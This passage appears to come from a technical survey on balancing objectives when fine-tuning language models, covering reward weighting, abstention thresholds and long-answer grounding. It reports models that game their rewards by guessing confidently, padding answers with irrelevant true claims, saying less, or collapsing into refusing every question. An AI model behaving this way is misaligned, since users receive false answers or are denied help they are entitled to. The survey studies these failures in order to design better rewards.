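No method changed truthfulness significantly on Gemma. On Qwen, every method improved it significantly, but MGDA-Decoupled improved it by only 0.3 of a point more than equal weights did. On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled significantly improved instruction following, helpfulness and overall quality, with the net win rate for overall quality rising by 2.3 points. MGDA-Decoupled had a higher net win rate than equal weights on all four objectives for both models, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues take as a sign that it gets closer to the Pareto front. However, the margins are small, and the significance tests compare each method with the untrained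 model, not with equal weights.

The gains may be small because honesty and truthfulness often agree, all four sets of pairs come from the same answers, and DPO's drift penalty pulls every objective towards the same reference model. A dataset in which the objectives disagree more, such as one that pairs refusals with attempted answers, would be a better test.

### Rewards on different scales

A weight controls an objective's influence only if the objectives' rewards vary by similar amounts. GRPO subtracts the group average from the total reward, so a reward that barely differs between answers has little effect, whatever its average. In the next example, the grounding reward is 0 or 1, the coverage scores are close together, and both objectives have a weight of 1.

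| Answer | Grounding | Coverage | Total | Advantage from the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | +1.06 | +0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.06 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 | +0.94 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.94 | +0.26 |

With ordinary GRPO, grounding decides the sign of every advantage and coverage makes only a slight difference, despite the equal weights.

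The last column uses the method from *GDPO* (2026), short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation. GDPO normalises each reward separately, by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and then adds the results. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also describes a final rescaling over the whole batch, which keeps the updates from getting larger as the number of rewards grows.

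GDPO mainly addresses a loss of information in GRPO. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that ordinary GRPO cannot distinguish answers with the same weighted total. For example, it gives the same advantage to the grounded answer that covers nothing and the ungrounded answer that covers everything, which both earned 0.5 under Wang and colleagues' reward. GDPO normalises each reward before combining them, so the two answers generally receive different advantages. *GDPO* reports that the method produced more distinct advantage values than GRPO in every test and avoided a training collapse that occurred with GRPO on mathematics problems. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used the method to train a model that answers questions from search results.

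Normalisation also changes the trade-off. In the table, answer 4 contains an unsupported claim but now has a positive advantage, while the fully grounded answer 3 has a negative one. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the 0.20 gap in coverage outweigh the gap of 1 in grounding. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) raises a similar objection in work on caregiver agents. With five separately normalised rewards, an attempt that scored 8 on its goal but violated a safety rule could get a higher advantage than a safe attempt that scored 5. An answer with an invented claim could outrank a modest but grounded one in the same way. A floor, or a reward that any violation reduces to zero, would prevent this.

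The variability of rewards also changes during training. *SAW* (2026) trained a model in tool use with equally weighted rewards for correctness and format, and the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing. The paper proposes weights that depend on the stage of training. Once a reward has levelled off, normalising it separately can exaggerate small differences. If 15 of 16 answers score 1.00 and the last scores 0.95, the last answer's normalised score is −3.87. A score of 0 would also normalise to −3.87, so a minor detector error could count as much as a completely false answer.

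### Weights as an input to the model

A sweep over weights produces a separate model for each setting. RiC and PARM avoid this by training a single model that accepts the desired balance as an input, so a user could ask for more precision on one question and more coverage on the next. An approximation that takes less compute is to train one model per objective and average their parameters in the desired proportions. Zhou and colleagues found that this worked less well than MODPO, but they compared the two only on helpfulness and harmlessness.

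Preference weights are harder to use than they sound. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that people seldom express preferences as weights, and they ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. The three models from the start of the section show how such a control can mislead. Suppose the user's weight on precision selects among A, B and C. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.60 changes nothing, because C wins throughout. Raising it from 0.64 to 0.66 switches to A, and coverage falls from 0.95 to 0.30. Someone can check whether a model meets a request for "at least 70% precision", but nobody can tell by looking at an answer whether it respects a weight of 0.6.

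Agnihotri and colleagues report scores for RiC and PARM at their best weight inputs. These scores show how well the models can perform, but not whether changing the weights has the effect a user expects.

The priorities could depend on the request. A question about a drug dose calls for high precision, even if the answer is incomplete, while someone who wants every possible cause of an engine fault may accept a few doubtful suggestions. FLAME does a simple version of this by applying its factuality pairs only to prompts that need factual knowledge. A finer version would need a model or a written policy to classify requests. If the dose question were misclassified as brainstorming, the language model could follow the priorities for brainstorming exactly and still give a dangerous answer.

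### Who chooses the weights

The methods differ in what they require the developer to decide and in where the objectives merge.

| Method | What the developer sets | Where the objectives merge |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Weights | In one composite reward inside the loss |
| MOPO | A primary objective, and floors or a rule for setting them | In a weighted sum whose weights change during training |
| RACO | Weights and the size of the correction, $c$ | In the update, after a separate gradient for each objective |
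| MGDA and MGDA-Decoupled | No weights | In the update, after a separate gradient for each objective |
| GDPO | Weights, often equal | In the advantage, after separate normalisation |

A training run without explicit weights can still favour some objectives over others. MGDA-Decoupled and the version with gradients of length 1 did best on different objectives for Qwen, although neither uses stated priorities, so the balance came from the algorithm. The choice of objectives also affects the balance. For example, training on two citation scores and one coverage score gives citations more influence than coverage before anyone sets a weight.

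Vári-Kakas and colleagues regard this as a question of fairness. Preference data reflect the annotators' backgrounds and the priorities of the institution that collected them, and a fixed sum tends to favour objectives that are easy to optimise or common in the data. For factual errors, it would favour those a program can easily detect, such as missing citations, over omissions, which are much harder to detect.

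The weights in use have little evidence behind them. Trust-Align bases its weights mostly on how often one model made each error. Vári-Kakas and colleagues chose equal weights as a neutral baseline because their four datasets had the same source and no obvious ranking, and they accept that some applications may need a different balance. MOPO's floors depend on the model's own recent scores. None of these choices is based on a measurement of how much an error harms the reader.

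Developers could collect such evidence because a weight implies an exchange rate. A precision weight of 0.65 makes one point of precision worth about 1.9 points of coverage. Developers could show doctors, lawyers or students answers from models A and C and ask which model they would rather use. Choosing A implies a precision weight above 0.65, and choosing C implies one below it. Zhou and colleagues train a range of models, which lets different groups compare actual answers before anyone commits to a weight.

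The same test could also show that no weight is right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that MODPO assumes human preferences combine linearly, which may be false. Someone offered all three models might pick B because A omits too much and C is wrong too often. No weighted sum of average precision and coverage can represent that preference.

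## Wrong answers against unneeded refusals

The trade-off between wrong answers and unneeded refusals is easy to calculate from the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. If an abstention and a wrong answer earn the same reward, as they often do, the best strategy is to guess.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a user asks when the Skerrow Point lighthouse was first lit, and the model's best guess, 1871, has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, answering scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the model believes about the correct answer, because some answer must have a chance of scoring the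 point and an abstention has none.

Kalai and colleagues use this result to explain why false answers survive fine-tuning. Pretraining produces the errors because some facts are too rare in the training text to learn. If a fifth of birthdays appear there exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Fine-tuning could teach the model to admit these gaps, but developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

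### The answering threshold

Let $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$ be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering has the higher expected reward when

$$p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w > r_a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > t = \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

The threshold $t$ also gives the exchange rate between the two errors:

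$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_a}.$$

The numerator is the gain from replacing a wrong answer with an abstention, and the denominator is the loss from replacing a correct one.

Published rewards imply very different thresholds. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1, 0 and −1. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses 2, 1 and −1. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1, 0.1 and 0 for short answers. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing $t$ first, then setting the penalty for a wrong answer to $t/(1-t)$.

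| Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Threshold | Correct answers worth giving up to avoid one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Enhancing Reliability* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Kalai and colleagues, $t = 0.9$ | 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No limit |

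For $t = 0.75$ the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2. Binary RAR is the most favourable to refusals because it gives them full reward.

Other parts of a composite reward can move the threshold. KnowRL trains models that write out their reasoning before answering, and it adds one reward for correct formatting and another for the share of facts in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports. Under Ren and colleagues' formula, reasoning with no checkable facts gets 0 for factual support. If the reasoning before a refusal has no checkable facts, and half the facts in the reasoning before an attempted answer are supported, the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/2.

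The threshold describes the best strategy, but training may not produce that strategy. Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Training with KnowRL cut wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share of correct answers stayed at 1.7%, so refusals account for the entire drop in wrong answers. The trained model still attempted 59% of the questions and got fewer than 3% of those right, far below the two-thirds accuracy at which answering becomes better than refusing.

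The model in *Enhancing Reliability* refused more, despite a much lower threshold. On SimpleQA, wrong answers from Qwen3-4B fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and correct ones from 2.7% to 1.8%, which leaves about 85% unanswered. When a model knows so few of the answers, even a threshold of 0.1 favours refusing most questions. Wang and colleagues also found that models learn to refuse more quickly than they learn to answer correctly. With a second model, MiMo-7B, wrong answers on trivia questions fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, and accuracy rose substantially only after that.

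### TruthRL's three-valued reward

Wei and colleagues trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using either a binary reward (1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else) or the three-valued reward. If a group consists of two responses to the lighthouse question, "1902" and "I don't know", the binary reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward gives them −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the wrong date gets an advantage of −1 and the abstention gets +1.

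The same threshold applies to larger groups. An abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive when the group's mean reward is negative, which happens when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +0.30. If one of the wrong answers were correct instead, it would get −0.30. Wei and colleagues say that every group with both a correct answer and an abstention discourages abstention, but by their formula this is true only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

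The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The last column is the average over CRAG and three question sets not used in training.

| Training | CRAG, with retrieved documents | Four datasets, without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 / 49.3 / 0.0 | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 |
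| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 |
| GRPO, three-valued reward | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies, but it also produced the most correct answers. On CRAG, the three-valued reward produced 3.7 points fewer correct answers than the binary reward and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, which is better for anyone whose threshold is above about 0.16. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the three-valued model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary model answered nearly all of them wrongly.

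The team also changed the reward for abstaining and kept the other two fixed.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As caution increases, each further step loses more correct answers and prevents fewer wrong ones. Moving from −0.5 to 0 reduced correct answers by 1.1 points and wrong answers by 7.5. Moving from 0 to +0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6.

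Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 is best, but they measure performance as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which builds in the neutral reward's threshold. If each abstention counts for half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. The experiment shows that the reward changes the model's behaviour as intended, but it can't show which reward is best.

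### Collapse into constant abstention

A fixed three-valued reward can also push a model into refusing everything. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, traced this to the groups that GRPO samples early in training. Among groups that mix abstentions with other responses, the most common kind contained only abstentions and wrong answers. In such a group, abstention gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is higher than a wrong answer's. Lowering the abstention reward towards that of a wrong answer doesn't reduce this advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One abstention among three wrong answers gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9.

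Each of these updates is reasonable for its own question, but abstention spreads to questions the model could have learned to answer. Once every response in every group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and training stops. With batches of 64, the three-valued reward quickly drove Llama-3.1-8B to 100% abstention. Larger batches reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell early in training. Amatya and colleagues saw KnowRL collapse in the same way at its released learning rate.

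KARL changes the reward according to whether the group shows that the model can answer:

- If at least one response in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
- If no response is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1.

In the earlier group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the abstention's advantage changes from +0.30 to −0.58.

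This rule lowers the threshold. Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group are attempts, each with probability $p$ of being correct. If the eighth is also an attempt, its expected reward is $2p - 1$. If it is an abstention, it earns +1 only if all seven attempts fail, so its expected reward is $2(1-p)^7 - 1$. Answering is better when $p > (1-p)^7$, which holds when $p$ is above about 20%. The threshold rises as more of the group abstains.

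The rule still rewards abstention in groups that have no correct answer, so KARL trains in two stages. In the first, half of the training questions use a plain binary reward, under which those groups produce no update. The other half use the new rule, which keeps the model able to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the new rule, and the model abstains on questions it kept getting wrong.

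Both kinds of question are necessary in the first stage. When Gao, Huang and colleagues used only the binary reward there, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore the behaviour because it had no abstentions to reinforce. When they used only the new rule, correct answers fell from 42.7% to 36.0%.

The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on Natural Questions, the dataset used for training.

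| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL gave more correct answers than TruthRL but also more wrong ones, so the better method depends on the user's threshold. KARL is better for Llama if the threshold is below 0.60, and for Qwen if it is below 0.43. KARL ranks first on both models by the paper's own score, but that score, like Wei and colleagues' measure, has a particular trade-off built in.

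KARL's advantage was clearer on biomedical questions, which were not part of its training. Llama answered 57.7% of these correctly and 9.5% wrongly with KARL, compared with 39.0% and 4.0% with TruthRL. KARL would be preferable up to a threshold of about 0.77. Gao, Huang and colleagues note that three categories are too coarse for long answers.

A collapse can occur even when training works. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the abstention reward for two small models on medical exam questions with four options, plus "I don't know". Correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers −1. Each cell shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

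| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.38 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had no option to abstain. Answering everything would therefore earn it −0.06 per question on average, which is more than an abstention reward of −0.25 but less than one of 0. At that accuracy, a model that can't tell which of its answers are right earns the most by refusing everything when the abstention reward is 0 or higher, and Granite moved sharply in that direction. Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering everything would earn it 0.35, more than any abstention reward in the test, and it could abstain selectively without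 being pushed to refuse everything.

Jha and colleagues say that moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. That matches the results for Qwen but not for Granite, whose correct answers vanished at 0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Models can also fail to abstain at all. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning. With an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained after training, since GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. This was solved by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It then abstained 39% of the time even with a reward of −0.5, but solved only 35% of the problems, down from 46%.

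### FAITH's four knowledge states

KARL estimates what a model knows from the responses it samples during training. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the estimate before training and gives the model the result. It samples six answers to each question, then measures the share that match the reference answer and the semantic entropy of all six, which is zero if the answers all mean the same thing and rises as their meanings diverge. It treats a question as known if at least one answer is correct, and the model's behaviour as "honest" if the entropy is zero.

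| State | Six answers to "When did the lighthouse first shine?" |
|---|---|
| Known, honest | 1871 every time |
| Known, not honest | 1871 four times, 1817 twice |
| Not known, honest | 1817 every time |
| Not known, not honest | 1817, 1850, 1902 and three other wrong years |

Preference training could most plausibly repair the second state, because the model can produce the right date but does so unreliably. The label "honest" is generous for the third state, which includes a model that repeats the same misconception six times.

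The training prompt gives the state in words, and the reward for an answer is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + R_{\text{uncertainty}}(s),$$

where $s$ is the state and the second term is +2, +1, −1 or −2. Dong and colleagues intend this to discourage the guessing that a binary reward encourages. But $s$ belongs to the question, so the second term adds the same amount to every answer to that question. As the formula stands, a wrong answer and an abstention still earn equal rewards, and the answering threshold is zero.

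If FAITH makes a model more cautious, the cause is more likely to be the state in the prompt than the reward. The complete system also uses a second model to revise each answer with retrieved Wikipedia passages. With Llama-3-8B, it correctly answered 74.3% of the questions that counted as known, on the datasets used for training. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the system also uses retrieval.

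### Where the balance should lie

Human ratings could in principle determine how heavily to weigh wrong answers against unneeded refusals, but they favour guessing. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 responses to general-knowledge questions. Different groups saw zero, two or four refusals, with or without a reason. Half of the other responses were true, and half were false answers that the team had deliberately generated.

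On a five-point satisfaction scale, people rated true answers about 0.75 higher than false ones, and answers of either kind about 1.9 higher than refusals. If these ratings were used as rewards, the threshold would fall below zero, so even an answer certain to be wrong would earn a higher reward than a refusal. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate, so being fooled does not fully explain why they preferred them to refusals. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on such preferences could learn to guess when it is uncertain.

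Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, a short explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Refusing also didn't increase trust in the system's other answers, which participants rated no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

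Ratings of the system as a whole, however, did not differ significantly between the groups. Only participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. A developer who looked only at ratings of single responses would overestimate how much refusals put people off. The participants also had nothing at stake and rated their satisfaction moments after reading each answer, so the ratings can't include the harm to someone who acts on a wrong drug dose.

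Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the user. They propose stating the threshold in the prompt instead, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and giving the penalty for mistakes. Vempala (2026), a co-author of the paper, calls this an "open rubric" in a later talk. When the penalty is hidden, a model tuned for one threshold does worse at another, but if the penalty is stated, a single model could do well at all of them by answering whenever its confidence exceeds the number in the prompt. Evaluators could check this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at several thresholds.

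Such a model would let a hospital and a quiz app use different thresholds without retraining, if its confidence estimates were accurate. The scheme works best for questions with a single answer. For open-ended requests, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, a rule as coarse as Binary RAR.

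## Accuracy against coverage in long answers

In a long answer, a model can state the facts it is likely to get right and leave out the rest, so the choice between answering and abstaining applies to each claim. A poorly designed reward can train the model to omit too much or to pad the answer with true but irrelevant statements.

### Saying less and padding

Suppose a user asks for a history of the Skerrow Point lighthouse, and the model could make eight relevant claims. The table adds them one at a time, from most to least likely to be true, and treats them as independent.

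| Claims in the answer | Chance that the newest claim is true | Expected true claims | Expected precision | Chance that every claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.83 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.63 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 4.33 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 4.83 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 5.13 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
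| 8 | 0.10 | 5.23 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Suppose a model can make up to eight claims in an answer, and the last has a 90% chance of being false. Rewarding the number of true claims still favours making all eight, whereas rewarding precision, or an answer with no false claims, favours making only one.

Training on precision can also encourage models to pad answers with trivial truths, because adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision whenever that claim is more likely to be true than the answer's other claims are on average. Such training can therefore make answers shorter or longer, and experiments have found both.

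### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a case of padding from their early experiments. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. To prevent this, they use a reward with three parts:

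$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, R_{\text{rel}}.$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that web search results support. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, and because it is logarithmic, the tenth supported claim adds more than the fiftieth. $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge model rates the answer higher than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. This is a composite reward, because GRPO receives only the sum.

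In the example below, the padded answer is the focused answer plus ten true but irrelevant claims. Only the focused answer wins the judge's comparison.

| Answer | $F$ of $T$ | Precision only | With relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 of 5 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.851 | 1.013 |
| Focused | 16 of 20 | 0.762 | 0.862 | 0.890 | 1.145 |
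| Padded | 26 of 30 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.872 | 1.168 |

Ranking by precision alone puts the padded answer first and the focused one last. Adding the relevance term moves the focused answer to the top, but a large enough weight on detail, $\lambda$, puts the padded one back in front. Even when $\lambda$ is zero, the relevance term offers limited protection against padding. With 16 irrelevant claims instead of ten, the padded answer would score 0.865 and beat the focused one despite losing the comparison.

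Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested the parts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers to 3,000 prompts, then ran GRPO on 4,000 more. A faster version of VERISCORE, which checks an answer in under five seconds instead of about two minutes, made it practical to score answers during training. The table averages results over six sets of long-form questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

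| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

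Training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims by over a quarter and cut unsupported claims by more than half. But GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers, which suggested to the team that some of the added facts were irrelevant.

With a small reward for detail, precision and the number of supported claims both improved again, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The team found more general statements in the answers that were true but had little to do with the question. Anyone who judged the six models only by precision and the number of supported claims would probably have chosen this one.

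The model trained for precision and relevance, without the detail term, had the highest win rate and produced the paper's main results. Adding the detail term with $\lambda = 0.01$ gave 13% more supported claims but lowered precision by one point and win rate by 2.6 points. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but its win rate fell below 50% again.

The relevance term seems to matter more than the choice of training algorithm. DPO on pairs ranked by precision reached 67.8% precision but a win rate of only 37.8%. GRPO on precision alone had a win rate 5.7 points higher, and adding relevance raised it by another 10.9 points. All these figures depend on automatic judges, because human checking would have cost too much.

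### Changing only the reward

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues measure whether an answer contains what the question called for, which a count of supported claims can't show. They use a checklist for each question, which they call a rubric. To build it, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each list required and optional points, and a third model merges the lists and removes duplicates, keeping at most 25 points.

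If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage score is

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\, r_c / r_t & \text{if a required point is missing,} \\ 0.8 + 0.2\, o_c / o_t & \text{if all required points are present.} \end{cases}$$

A complete answer gets 0.8 if the list has no optional points. Suppose the lighthouse question has three required points (the designer, the date of first light and the last keeper's departure) and two optional ones (the height and the cost). An answer with two required points and both optional ones scores 0.53, while an answer with only the three required points scores 0.8. The grounding score $G$ is stricter, since one unsupported or contradictory sentence reduces it from 1 to 0.

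The team trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a document attached. For each model, everything except the reward stayed the same:

- **Grounding only:** $G$.
- **Grounding, detail and relevance:** $G + 0.1 \log(1+F) + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}}$, where $F$ is the number of supported sentences. This adapts the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.
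- **Grounding and coverage:** $0.5\,G + 0.5\,C$.
- **Grounding, coverage and relevance:** $0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}}$.
- **Coverage only:** $C$.

The grounding, coverage and claim columns in the table show averages over four sets of factual questions. The last two columns cover tasks unlike the training prompts. CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from material in its prompt, and scores answers with checklists. The creative-writing score is a win rate against a fixed model.

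| Model and reward | Grounding | Coverage | Claims | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Grounding, detail, relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Grounding, coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Grounding, coverage, relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
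| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| **DeepSeek 8B**, untrained | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Grounding, detail, relevance | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Grounding, coverage | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Grounding, coverage, relevance | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Coverage only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

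The paper's summary table appears to swap the labels of the first two trained DeepSeek models, so the labels above follow its results for individual benchmarks. Those results also give different averages for DeepSeek with the three-part reward (0.451 for grounding and 0.436 for coverage), but either pair of averages is better than the untrained model's on both measures.

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled Qwen's grounding score but cut its coverage by about a quarter. Rewarding coverage alone did the opposite. Answers made over twice as many claims, and fewer than one in ten were fully grounded. Rewarding the three-part sum with coverage improved both scores. In early DeepSeek runs that rewarded only grounding, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the team added a penalty for very short answers. The grounding-only figures therefore come from training that already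 had some protection against this shortening.

The reward for detail had too little weight to stop DeepSeek from saying less. Cutting an answer from 13 supported sentences to four lowers the detail term by about 0.10, but a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that the answer is fully grounded makes up for this. On biographies written without a source document, this version of DeepSeek averaged under four claims, down from about 13.

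Qwen's average overstates how much coverage is lost by training only on grounding. About 70% of that loss comes from the biographies written without a document. On these, coverage was 0.39 before training and below 0.05 in every trained version, including the one rewarded only for coverage. Coverage fell under all five rewards, so the choice of reward can't explain the drop. Without those biographies, grounding-only training raises grounding from 0.252 to 0.548 and lowers coverage only from 0.483 to 0.433. The three-part sum also looks better, with grounding at 0.364 and coverage at 0.653.

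The trade-off is clearest on FACTS Grounding, where every question comes with a document. Grounding-only training raised Qwen's grounding from 0.44 to 0.81, but coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43 as the average number of claims halved. Training on the three-part sum gave a grounding score of 0.58 and a coverage score of 0.75.

On DeepSeek, the trade-off between grounding and coverage almost disappeared. Training on an equally weighted sum of the two matched grounding-only training on grounding and doubled its coverage. Wang and colleagues still prefer the three-part sum because it is the only reward that made both models better than their untrained versions at grounding and on both unfamiliar tasks. Small differences between the rewards should be read with caution because the two judge models sometimes disagreed widely. For biographies that untrained Qwen wrote with a source document, one judge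 scored coverage at 0.82 and the other at 0.36.

### Sums and gates

A gate, which multiplies grounding by coverage, trains a model differently from a reward that adds the two scores. The table shows the rewards and GRPO advantages for a group of four hypothetical answers.

| Answer | $G$ | $C$ | Gate, $G \times C$ | Advantage | Sum, $0.5\,G + 0.5\,C$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded and thin | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.6 | +0.48 |
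| Grounded and fairly full | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +1.63 | 0.8 | +1.26 |
| Ungrounded and full | 0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.82 | 0.4 | −0.29 |
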